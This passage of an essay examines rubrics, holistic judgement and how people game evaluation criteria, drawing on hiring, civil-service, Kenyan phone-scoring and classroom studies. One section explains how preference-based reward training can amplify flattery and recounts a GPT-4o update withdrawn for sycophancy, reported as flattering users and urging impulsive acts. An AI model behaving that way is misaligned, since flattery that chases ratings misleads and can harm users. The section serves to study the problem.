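The estimates fell mainly because of a change to a statistical correction. Employers see the later performance only of people they hired. If they hired those people for their interview scores, the scores cover a narrower range than the whole applicant pool's would. That hides part of the correlation, so researchers adjust the figure upwards. But about 80% of the studies test current employees whom the employer chose in some other way, so there is usually little to correct. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often applied the large correction to those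 studies too. Structured interviews were already ahead before the revision, which widened their lead.

The correlations vary a lot between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, the correlation for structured interviews is likely to be below 0.18, which is worse than the average for unstructured interviews. The equivalent figure for unstructured interviews is −0.01, so some of them predict nothing. The gap between the average scores of Black and White candidates is also smaller in structured interviews, at 0.23 standard deviations against 0.32.

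Structured interviews also standardise the questions and tie them to the job, so the whole effect can't be attributed to written criteria. Performance is also measured imperfectly, usually by the ratings of supervisors, who have their own tastes. Candidates don't normally see the scoring guide, so these figures show only how structure helps the judge.

### Working for whoever gives the rating

An employee has all year to win over a supervisor, while a job candidate has perhaps an hour with an interviewer. Economists call effort spent on winning over an evaluator "influence activities". These include useful work, such as doing the evaluator's tasks first or putting more effort into what the evaluator can see, as well as flattery and personal favours, which are not useful work.

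de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, tested for influence activities among 3,785 recent graduates in two Chinese provinces. The graduates worked in rural townships as government clerks, teachers and nurses on two-year contracts, and most hoped for a permanent post. Each had two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader. Both assigned tasks, but only one gave the rating that counted towards a permanent post. There were many anecdotes about graduates trying to please that supervisor, and the favours open to them included making tea and collecting the supervisor's children from school.

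The researchers chose one of each graduate's two supervisors at random as the evaluator. At the start, they told two-thirds of the graduates who their evaluator was. The rest knew only that a random draw would decide it at the end, about nine months later. They didn't tell the supervisors in either group.

Because the evaluator was chosen at random, the two supervisors should have given the same ratings on average. But when graduates knew who the evaluator was, the evaluator rated them 0.31 points higher than the other supervisor did on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. When graduates didn't know, there was no significant gap.

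The graduates' answers help explain the difference. Those who knew who their evaluator was were 7 percentage points more likely to say their most important task came from a particular supervisor if that supervisor was the evaluator. They also improved more in the areas the evaluator thought important. Neither pattern appeared among graduates who didn't know who their evaluator was.

Evaluators from the same county as the graduate gave ratings 0.19 points higher, but again only when the graduate knew who the evaluator was. Graduates seem to have found it easier to win over someone from home. Simple favouritism by evaluators would have raised ratings in both groups.

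Keeping the evaluator's identity secret also appears to have improved the work. Colleagues, who had no say in promotions, rated graduates in the secret group 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, similar to the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Graduates in the secret group also earned 2.3% more, through bonuses for things like attendance and overtime. The supervisor who wasn't the evaluator gave higher ratings in the secret group than in the other group, while the evaluator's ratings didn't differ significantly.

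About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, at similar rates in both groups, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs. The evidence for flattery is weaker than the evidence that graduates shifted their effort between tasks, because the researchers couldn't observe flattery directly. On average, 15% of graduates said handling the relationship with their supervisor was the hardest part of the job, and the figure was 3 percentage points lower in the secret group. Some of the higher ratings from colleagues may also reflect effort that moved from tasks only one supervisor saw to tasks the whole office saw, in which case those ratings overstate what the townships gained.

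The stakes were unusually high, since each extra point from the evaluator was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the chance of a permanent post. People with less to gain would probably put less effort into pleasing a supervisor. Secrecy about which supervisor would evaluate the graduate also worked here because two supervisors knew the graduate's work. Effort aimed at one of them had an even chance of being wasted, as with the coin toss in the theory of opacity. A manager who is the only judge can't use this kind of secrecy.

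### How a model learns a rater's taste

Developers have trained many language models on people's overall preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer, usually without scoring either against listed criteria. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

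The comparisons record which answer won but not why. Suppose that people choose an answer that opens with a compliment 60% of the time over an otherwise identical answer without one. In the standard method, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

To match the 60%, the score for the answer with the compliment has to be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That is a mild preference, but training can turn it into a strong habit. Developers usually limit how far training can take the model from its original behaviour, by subtracting a penalty of strength β. With the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of a compliment grow by a factor of

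(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

If β is 0.1, a typical value, that is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. A model that used to open one answer in ten with a compliment would now do so in more than 85% of them. Real training usually stops before this point, and other features of the answers matter too. Still, the calculation shows how a model can end up flattering people far more than the raters would have wanted, even if each rater likes compliments only a little.

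Models can learn to write long answers in the same way. If raters choose the longer of two answers slightly more often, perhaps because it looks more thorough, the model learns to write at length even when a short answer would serve the reader better. Researchers call this length bias.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

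OpenAI rewards its models using several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are the simplest form of holistic judgement. These ratings can be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

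OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes only the new reward. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may give an agreeable answer a thumbs-up and be worse off for following it only after the rating has been recorded.

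The tests before the release had the same gap. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, which isn't surprising if it had learned to please users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model.

Holistic judgement was probably part of the cause, but it also provided the only warning. Users rated single answers that were often about themselves. The testers had spent a lot of time with each new model and knew what the company wanted from it, so they noticed something that nobody was measuring.

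OpenAI also had a written standard against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. But none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy, so the standard had little effect. OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process and promised to block releases over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good.

People and models can still aim for a standard that isn't written down. If a manager drops the written criteria, the engineers will try to suit the manager's taste instead.

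## Experiments that tell people the scoring rule

Without written criteria, people work to whatever they think the judge likes. To find out how knowing the rule changes their behaviour, researchers have to deliberately vary who knows it. The Chinese civil service experiment did something similar by varying whether workers knew who would evaluate them. An experiment in Kenya gave some smartphone users the formula that set their pay and told others only what the formula was meant to detect. Accounting researchers have also tested whether people paid according to a measure forget that it stands for something else.

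### Paying people to use their phones like someone else

Several companies in Kenya lend small sums through smartphone apps. The lenders have little financial history to go on, so they score applicants partly on how they use their phones. This gives borrowers a reason to work out the scoring. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

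Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built an app that imitated these lenders, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and how often they charged the battery. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app offered cash rewards in weekly challenges instead.

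In some weeks, participants received a small payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their normal phone use. In other weeks, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to measure how easily people could change each behaviour.

In the main test, which came last, a participant might read that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like someone intelligent, married or good with technology. A random draw decided whether participants learned only the target or also saw the formula. One formula started at 200 shillings, took off 1 shilling for every ten texts sent and another for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, and added 5 shillings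 for every ten calls made. Participants who saw a formula also had a calculator with sliders for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. Nobody who had seen the formula for a target later received the same challenge with the formula hidden.

### What was cheap to change

The researchers estimated a cost for changing each behaviour. Turned around, those costs give the response to a reward of one cent per action.

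| Behaviour | Extra actions in a week for each cent offered per action |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 18 |
| Calls made | 2 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 0.2 |

Texts were cheap to send and calls were more expensive. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, though the difference was small for texts, perhaps because people can ask their friends to text them. Simple counts were easier to change than averages and measures of variation. People could send more texts whenever they liked, but a reward for changing the average length of their calls had almost no effect.

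The exact numbers are uncertain. A simpler estimate for texts sent gives 25 extra texts for each cent, with a standard error of 16. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, and self-reported skill with technology explained only a little of the variation.

### How to fit a rule that expects gaming

A standard prediction rule treats phone use as fixed. Suppose it uses one behaviour, x, and pays α + βx, where α is a fixed sum and β is the payment per action. If y is the amount that a person should receive, given their true income, the computer chooses α and β to make the average of

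(y − α − βx)²

as small as possible in the weeks without rewards for changing behaviour.

Björkegren and colleagues add an assumption about what people do when they learn the rule. Each further departure from someone's normal behaviour costs them more than the one before, so they keep going until the next one costs as much as it earns. That happens after γβ/c extra actions, where c is the average difficulty of changing the behaviour and γ is how good this person is at changing it. The robust rule therefore minimises the average of

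(y − α − β(x + γβ/c))²

β now appears twice, because the weight on a behaviour also determines how much people will change it. For each possible weight, the computer works out how people would respond and then how well the rule would predict their incomes from the altered behaviour.

If everyone were equally good at gaming, γ would be the same for all. Everyone's score would rise by the same amount, so the ranking would not change, and lowering α would cancel the rise. Gaming damages the predictions because some people do more of it than others, so a high score may come from a high income or from skill at changing one's phone habits.

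The formula also shows why a smaller weight helps. Gaming adds γβ²/c to a person's score, while the genuine information contributes βx. Halving the weight β halves the information's contribution but cuts the distortion to a quarter. Reducing the weight on an easily faked criterion is therefore often better than removing the criterion.

The standard rule for income took off about 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received and 0.63 cents for each call made. The robust rule took off only 0.11 cents for each text sent, which cut the distortion from that behaviour by more than 90%. It also replaced received texts with evening texts, which were harder to change, and kept most of the weight on calls.

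### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured how far each rule's payments were from what people should have received. Averaged over eight targets, the typical errors (root mean squared errors, which give large mistakes more weight) were as follows.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% (with a standard error of about 6 percentage points). If a lender disclosed its formula and switched to the robust rule at the same time, its error would rise by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. The robust rule performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when kept secret.

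These figures are higher than the ones in an earlier draft. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), as revised in July 2023, put the loss at 17% for standard rules and 6% for robust ones, and the loss from disclosing and switching together at less than 8%. The comparable figures are now 23%, 11% and 9.3%. The robust rule does better in both versions, but the size of the loss depends noticeably on how the researchers analyse the data.

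The result also depends on which participants are included. Some had already taken part in a challenge that paid them for one of the behaviours in the formula, and might have learned from it. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) repeats the comparison without them. The standard rule's error is then $5.12 when the rule is secret and $4.68 when it is disclosed, so disclosure no longer does any harm. The secret figure is too imprecise to show that disclosure helps, with a standard error five times as large as before, but the change does make the 23% look fragile. The robust rule's advantage once people know the formula is better supported, since its error in this smaller group is $4.11, against $4.68 for the standard rule.

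The loss also varied between targets. For income, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by less than 4%. This may be partly because the rewards for gaming were small. Under the formula with a bonus for calls, ten more calls earned a participant 5 cents, which might not have covered the cost of the calls. A real lender that approves everyone above a cut-off would give people just below it a much stronger reason to change.

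Björkegren and colleagues also chose targets for which the standard and robust rules differed enough to be worth comparing. They point out that this favours targets whose rules are sensitive to gaming. A typical target might therefore show a smaller loss.

### Guessing a secret formula

Participants who knew the target but not the formula had the same reason to change their behaviour as those who knew both, but they didn't know how to change it. When the formula was secret, 38.5% of the estimated changes across all the challenges went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when participants could see it.

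Income is again an example. High earners in the study made more calls and sent fewer texts. Participants who had to guess seem to have done the opposite, making about five fewer calls and sending about 12 more texts in the week. Those who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four estimates is precise enough to rely on alone, but the pattern across all the challenges is fairly clear.

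Secrecy protected the formulas here because they relied on correlations that few people would guess. The Chinese graduates knew their supervisors and could more easily find out what pleased them. Engineers who have worked for the same manager for years are more like the graduates, so a manager who withholds a rubric from them probably gets less protection than a lender who hides a formula.

### Lessons for someone weighting a rubric

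Few managers can run a field experiment to find out how easily people could fake each criterion. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, including some researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards for various phone behaviours. The predictions correlated only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour. In simulations for the income target, a robust rule built on these guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement possible with the experimental measurements. For the intelligence target, the guesses made almost no difference. A manager's rough sense of which criteria are easy to fake may therefore be worth using, though two simulated targets are thin evidence.

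The model was often wrong about how much gaming would happen. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. The method seems to work by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, which doesn't require an accurate forecast of how much gaming there would be.

A manager could also wait until people game the rubric and then revise it. Companies often do this by refitting prediction rules to recent data. But each new rule is fitted to the way people gamed the previous one. In one of the researchers' simulations, this made the weights swing back and forth. People gamed an easily changed behaviour when the rule gave it a high weight, so the next rule gave it almost no weight. People then stopped, and the behaviour looked informative again. In simulations based on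 the Kenyan data, repeated refitting nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule.

The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about rubrics is that nobody produced any work. It measured how accurately the app classified people, which is like measuring whether a manager's ratings still separate strong engineers from weak ones. It can't show whether anyone's engineering would get better or worse. Making more phone calls doesn't raise a person's income, so every change in behaviour only made people harder to classify.

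The formulas were also very weak proxies. In the weeks without incentives, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The experiment therefore tests the case in which Cofone and Strandburg expect disclosure to do the most harm.

Under a good rubric, some of the behaviour that is easiest to change is behaviour the manager wants. Suppose engineers could easily learn to explain how their team would notice a failure, and some learned faster than others. A rule fitted as in the Kenyan experiment would give this criterion less weight, because the quick learners' improvement would obscure who had been good at it beforehand. That would be sensible if the manager only wanted to identify the engineers who were already good, but counterproductive if the manager wanted to get everyone to plan for failures.

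### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The Kenyan participants presumably knew that making phone calls wouldn't make them rich. But people who work with a measure for a long time may forget that it differs from what it is meant to measure. For example, a manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction, and who sees a survey score every month, may come to think of the score as customer satisfaction.

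Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, use the term surrogation for chasing a score in the belief that it is the goal. Someone who games a measure also chases the score, but knows that it differs from the goal. A change in pay should therefore stop the gaming but may not correct the mistaken belief.

Their explanation, drawn from psychology, is that people faced with a difficult question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, they may answer "What was the survey score?" instead of "Are our customers happy?" *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* offers some support. It reports that brain regions that respond more strongly to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more strongly to phrases describing measures than to phrases describing strategies. This fits the idea that measures are easier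 to hold in mind, but it doesn't show that the difference leads people to make worse decisions.

Choi and colleagues predicted that people would be most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less prone when it depended on several measures of the same goal. Two experiments supported both predictions. Self-interest alone can't explain the tendency, because it persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when they changed the pay so that maximising the measure cost participants money.

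In a later experiment, reported in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to read about a company and make decisions as its managers. Some received fixed pay and others received performance-based pay. Akinyele also varied whether the company valued control and accountability or flexibility and innovation. Those paid for performance showed significantly more surrogation, while the company's culture made no detectable difference. With about 20 people for each combination of pay and culture, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of culture. Participants also only read a few paragraphs about the company's values, which is a poor substitute for working there.

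Black, Meservy and colleagues (2021), in *Surrogation Fundamentals*, found that surrogation can occur when managers receive a measure with no pay attached. This casts doubt on the advice drawn from Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder example, that the owner can safely tell the builder what good work is as long as the wage stays fixed. In their model, a list of criteria without rewards does no harm because people always know what the owner wants. But if the list changes people's idea of good work, an incomplete one can do some damage even with no rewards attached.

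The finding about several measures suggests that a rubric for design documents could include three criteria for reliability: how the team would notice a failure, how quickly it could undo a change, and what happened the last time something similar broke. An engineer who sees all three is less likely to mistake any one of them for reliability. But using several measures doesn't solve the problem of the writer with ten hours, who could understand that both facts and topics mattered and still spend nearly all the time on topics because they earned more points.

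These experiments are short, and the participants often know little about the business beyond what the researchers have told them. An engineer who has spent years repairing a system has plenty of other evidence about its reliability and may be harder to mislead, but years of being rated could have the opposite effect. A brief experiment can't show which matters more. It can show that people make decisions as if the measure were the goal, but not how much that would cost a real company.

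Researchers have found two ways to reduce surrogation while keeping the measure. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that people were less prone to it when they had helped select the strategy the measures were meant to serve. Joining the discussion without a say in the choice did not appear to have the same effect. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting*, let people explain their decisions in words as well as through the measure. They made fewer decisions that served the measure at the expense of the goal, and they were less likely to confuse the measure with the goal. Bentley's explanation is that people who have bent their decisions towards a measure come to believe in it partly to justify those decisions.

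## Studies of rubrics in classrooms

Classrooms give better evidence than the Kenyan experiment, which couldn't show whether written criteria improve work. In a classroom, researchers can give a rubric to some students, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups produce.

### How much rubrics raise performance

Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) pooled studies of rubrics in a meta-analysis, *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy*. They included only peer-reviewed studies in English that had a control group and in which students used rubrics individually. Of the 2,564 papers they screened, 24 studies qualified, and 21 of those measured academic performance.

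Some of the studies were true experiments, which assigned the rubric at random. But about two-thirds of the performance results came from quasi-experiments, which often compare existing classes, so the students with the rubric may have been stronger to begin with.

The studies used different marking scales, so the researchers converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

g = (average mark with a rubric − average mark without) / standard deviation of the marks

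They also applied a small correction for studies with few students. If essay marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.45 means that students with a rubric scored 4.5 points higher on average. If the marks also follow a bell curve, the average student with a rubric did better than about 67% of students without one, and a randomly chosen student with a rubric would outscore a randomly chosen student without one about 62% of the time.

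Panadero and colleagues also looked at self-regulated learning (planning and monitoring one's own work) and self-efficacy (a student's confidence that they can do the task).

| Outcome | Studies | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Where the average student with a rubric would rank among those without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, uncorrected | 21 | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 72nd percentile |
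| Performance, assuming moderate publication bias | 21 | 0.45 | not given | 67th percentile |
| Performance, assuming severe publication bias | 21 | 0.33 | not given | 63rd percentile |
| Self-regulated learning | 5 | 0.23 | −0.15 to 0.60 | 59th percentile |
| Self-efficacy | 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 | 57th percentile |

Publication bias arises because a study that finds no effect is less likely to be published. The figure of 0.45 applies if a clearly insignificant result was half as likely to be published as a significant one, and the figure of 0.33 applies if it was three-tenths as likely. The statistical checks for bias gave mixed results. Despite the rule about peer review, the studies include two doctoral dissertations, whose release doesn't depend on whether the results interest journal editors. Both found effects close to zero.

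In 12 studies, the researchers had also tested students beforehand, so Panadero and colleagues could compare how much each group improved. This accounts for any difference between the groups at the start. The effect was 0.38, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.75.

The evidence on the other two outcomes, self-regulated learning and self-efficacy, is thin. The interval for self-regulated learning includes zero, so rubrics may have had no effect on it. The interval for self-efficacy is above zero, although the paper's abstract mistakenly gives figures from a separate calculation about self-regulated learning (−0.81 to 0.91). However, an earlier meta-analysis of self-assessment found that students who used rubrics ended up less confident than those who didn't.

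The performance results vary so much that the average does not reliably predict what will happen in any one classroom. Panadero and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study of the same kind could lie anywhere from −0.56 to 1.70. If the true effects follow a bell curve around the uncorrected average, about one in six is negative.

Almost none of the factors tested explained the variation in effects. The number of criteria and the number of quality levels in the rubric made no detectable difference. The average effect was larger in higher education (0.76) than in schools (0.37), but the difference was not statistically significant.

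The effect of the rubric is also hard to separate from the effect of self- and peer assessment. According to the meta-analysis, students in every study assessed their own or one another's work as well as receiving a rubric, though a later review by the same team lists three studies in which they did neither kind of assessment. Some of the gain may therefore come from rereading a draft critically, which students could also do without a rubric.

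### Marking the work with the rubric that students saw

Suppose a teacher marks essays out of 20, and the marks have a standard deviation of 4. The rubric gives 2 points for discussing an opposing view. Hardly any students do this unprompted, but nearly all those who see the rubric do, which raises their average by 1.8 points. That one criterion alone produces a g of 0.45, as large as the corrected effect in the meta-analysis.

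Some of those students will have thought hard about the opposing view and written a better essay, while others will have added two dull sentences that the marker accepted. Both kinds of essay get the same mark, so if researchers mark the essays with the rubric that only one group saw, they can't tell whether that group learned to write better or only to meet the listed criteria. Hiding the students' names from the marker would prevent favouritism but wouldn't help with this problem.

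Researchers could check whether students' gains extend beyond the rubric by giving a separate test to students who had the rubric and those who didn't, or by asking readers who have never seen it for an overall verdict on each essay. They could also set a new task some months later without the rubric. People who train language models can run a similar check by scoring answers on criteria left out of training.

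Panadero and colleagues didn't examine whether the effect depended on how researchers marked the work. They rated the quality of each study on a 14-point scale, giving more credit for a validated test than for a task designed by the teacher. But they didn't deduct points when researchers marked students on the same rubric the students had been using. In their conclusion, they say that rubrics are also used to judge whether students have improved, "possibly reenforcing the effect even further".

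*Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) describes 15 of the better individual studies in more detail. A 2015 study by Sáiz-Manzanares and colleagues, which tested students' knowledge of structural engineering, came closest to using a separate test. Its eight effects averaged 0.16, well below the pooled figure. Six were between 0 and 0.11, and the other two were 0.38 and 0.74. Even this test may not have been fully separate, since the researchers used rubrics to evaluate the students' knowledge.

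Bohlin's 2000 dissertation, by contrast, found no gain from teaching fourth-graders a rubric, even though their answers were marked on the same criteria. The students answered science questions, such as whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. The rubric asked for science words, details and an answer that was complete and made sense, so the children could have gained points by adding a few details and scientific terms. The effects were −0.07 and −0.05.

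Jonsson and colleagues suggest that the rubric covered how the children should present an answer but not what the answer was. A child who doesn't know why loose sugar dissolves faster gets little help from a reminder to include details. In a 2002 dissertation on science writing in junior high school, Brewer used a similar rubric and found an effect of −0.05.

The largest gains came in writing, where a rubric can describe more of what the marker is looking for. In a 2008 study by Andrade and colleagues, elementary school pupils underlined key phrases in the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", and then marked the places in their drafts that met each criterion. If they found none, they wrote themselves a reminder to add what was missing in the final version. The effects ranged from 0.66 to 0.99. In a 2022 study by Lipnevich and colleagues, high school students revised a first draft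 using a rubric, examples of good work or both, and the effects ranged from 0.92 to 1.62.

Matching a draft to the rubric phrase by phrase is a good way both to learn what a persuasive essay needs and to pick up points. If rubrics teach the skills they describe, the gains should be large in writing and small in tests of knowledge. But the same pattern would appear if students were only fitting their essays to the listed criteria.

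Jonsson and colleagues mention no study in which readers who hadn't seen the rubric judged the work as a whole, although they weren't looking for one. Their eight questions about each study included when students received the rubric and whether they could revise, but none asked how the researchers marked the final work. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that rubrics help students produce more of what teachers ask for, but weaker evidence that the work improves in ways the rubric doesn't mention or that students keep the skill once the rubric is gone.

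### What the more successful studies had in common

Jonsson and colleagues wanted to know why rubrics worked well in some classrooms and not in others. They took the 15 studies that scored at least 7 out of 14 for quality and split the effects at the median, 0.41. Seven studies had all their effects above the median, six had all of them below it, and two had some on each side.

Jonsson and colleagues concluded that the more successful studies shared two features. A teacher, or sometimes someone else, explained what the criteria meant and how to use them. Students also produced work, got feedback or assessed it themselves, and then revised it. In Lipnevich's study, for example, teachers went through the criteria and showed students how to use them to improve a draft. In a less successful study of online discussions, the researchers only posted the rubric on the forum. However, Jonsson and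 colleagues are inconsistent about which of two studies by the same researchers had the poor results, so this contrast is weak evidence.

Their conclusion is plausible, but a count of the features they recorded supports it only weakly. The table leaves out the two mixed studies and includes a feature only where the review clearly records it for all the students who had a rubric.

| Feature | Seven more successful studies | Six less successful studies |
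|---|---|---|
| Someone explained the rubric | 6 | 3 |
| Students learned how to use it to improve their work | 7 | 4 |
| Students received feedback | 6 | 5 |
| Students could revise their work | 6 | 4 |

Three of the six less successful studies had all four features. Jonsson and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such coarse categories, since "feedback" might mean a teacher's detailed comments or a classmate's quick opinion. They attribute the three exceptions to faults in the rubrics. Two studies used the science rubrics that omitted the scientific content, and the third used a rubric for stories that its own researchers admitted primary school pupils would find hard to interpret. These explanations make sense, but Jonsson and colleagues arrived at them after seeing which studies were less successful, and they recommend treating their findings mainly as hypotheses.

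Still, a manager would lose little by acting on these studies. Engineers already write a design document, get comments from colleagues and revise it. A manager could explain the criteria using an old document as an example, then ask reviewers to refer to them when commenting on a draft. The engineers would then get advice based on the rubric, and time to use it, before they were rated.

The science studies also suggest a limit on what a manager should expect from a rubric. A criterion on risks can remind an engineer to explain how the team would notice a failure, but an engineer who doesn't understand how the system fails will need to learn that some other way.

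### Criteria compliance

Harry Torrance, a British education researcher, thinks that a process of explaining, checking and revising, similar to the one Jonsson and colleagues recommend, can itself do harm. *Assessment as learning?* (Torrance, 2007) drew on a study of education and training after compulsory schooling. He argued that students with explicit criteria turn to surface strategies and "criteria compliance", doing what the list requires instead of learning. He wanted education to encourage independent thinking, and he expected fixed criteria to make everyone think alike. The paper's subtitle includes feedback, along with explicit objectives and criteria, among the things that "can come to dominate learning".

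Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 93 passages from 27 publications that criticised rubrics. They found that few of the critics had direct or strong evidence, and that several relied on anecdotes or their own experience. They also thought many critics wrongly assumed that rubrics were only for high-stakes tests and final grades.

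*Revitalising rubrics*, an article for teachers by Campbell and Bokhove, summarises the reply to Torrance's objection. Panadero and Jonsson say that the research tends to show the opposite of criteria compliance: students use rubrics to understand what teachers expect, manage their own learning and do better on their tasks.

But better marks don't answer Torrance's objection, because students who merely complied with the criteria would get better marks too. Evidence that rubrics help students manage their own learning would answer it more directly, but the meta-analysis that Panadero and Jonsson later published with colleagues found only a small average effect on self-regulated learning, with an interval that included zero. Panadero and Jonsson are right that nobody has shown criteria compliance to be common, though nobody has shown it to be rare either.

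Their point about stakes is stronger. They accept that some students will study to the assessment when a lot depends on the result, but they blame the stakes, not the rubric. That fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder example, where the reward causes the harm, not the list. A teacher who uses a rubric only to help students improve their drafts probably has little reason to worry about this.

The classroom studies are less reassuring for a manager who uses a rubric to decide promotions. Panadero and colleagues tested 11 possible explanations for why their results varied, but how much depended on the mark was not one of them. The large gains in some classrooms may not carry over to a workplace where the rubric determines people's pay.

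### What a list of criteria leaves out

Royce Sadler, an Australian assessment researcher, doubts that fixed criteria can capture quality even when nobody is trying to exploit them. His paper *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) is about essays, designs, performances and other work with no single right answer. A typical rubric for written work has 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had earlier collected more than 50 from published lists, and he thought there were more. Any rubric of reasonable length therefore leaves out most of the qualities a reader might care about, including some that may be impossible to put into words.

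He describes what happens when a marker thinks an essay is brilliant but its scores on the criteria add up to less than the top grade. Some markers accept the total, while others raise the individual scores until the total matches their overall verdict, and are reluctant to tell students or colleagues that they do this. Sometimes a marker can say exactly which unlisted quality makes the essay so good, but giving credit for it would break the promise to judge everyone by the published list. If the marker credits it under one of the listed criteria instead, the student gets a misleading explanation of the grade.

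Sadler also objects to adding up scores for separate criteria. An essay that barely addresses the question can still earn points for presentation. When a reader scores each criterion separately, the total doesn't reflect how the qualities work together. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and in any pair the value of one quality may depend on the other.

Panadero and Jonsson again answer that the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Sadler did base his account on conversations with academics, and he gives no figures for how often the problems occur or how much they change grades. But some of his points, such as the one about adding up scores, don't need figures.

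In their summary of the reply, Campbell and Bokhove cite a 2011 study by Bloxham and colleagues as better evidence about marking. It found that university markers tended to reach an overall judgement first and turn to the criteria afterwards. This supports Sadler's description of marking. It also suggests that an incomplete list of criteria may distort grades less than he feared, because markers work around it. But then students who study the list are aiming at something other than what decides their grade.

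Sadler accepts that overall verdicts can be unreliable. He grants that a marker who has just read several excellent essays may be too hard on an average one, that knowing a student's personality can affect the grade, and that markers may become more lenient or more severe as they work through a pile. Earlier reviews found that rubrics reduce some of the disagreement between judges. Sadler also acknowledges that, without an independent measure of an essay's quality, nobody can settle whether overall verdicts or rubrics are more accurate.

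His most useful suggestion is a test of whether a list of criteria is good enough. The test is to look for work that is clearly outstanding but doesn't excel on every criterion, and then to look for, or create, work that does well on every criterion but isn't very good. If both attempts fail, the list covers quality well.

A manager could try this on old design documents before giving anyone the rubric. The second search is especially valuable because it imitates an engineer who cares only about the score. If a colleague can write a poor document in an afternoon and get full marks for it, the rubric shouldn't yet affect anyone's rating.

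Sadler later added that students may not understand written criteria at all, because words can't convey a standard to someone who has never seen work that meets it. He wanted students to learn what quality is by evaluating real examples. Panadero and Jonsson have better evidence on this point, since students in several studies said they valued rubrics and could use them. Teachers can combine the two approaches, as the teachers in Lipnevich's study did when they showed students how to use both a rubric and sample essays.

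### Students who ask only about format

A more recent complaint is about what years of rubrics do to people. Nathan Bennett, a management professor at Georgia State University, describes a help session for MBA students in *Why the Rubric Generation Won’t Be Ready for Work* (2026), published by AACSB, an association of business schools. The students had to write a term paper on how a real organisation's leaders should respond to a new opportunity. Bennett was ready to discuss evidence and counterarguments, but the students asked about page counts, citation formats, margins, line spacing and headings, and nobody asked about the substance.

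Bennett thinks that students who have always had explicit criteria come to depend on them, and then struggle at work, where a manager may ask for a briefing without saying what it should contain. In his view, every rubric deprives students of practice in deciding for themselves what good work is.

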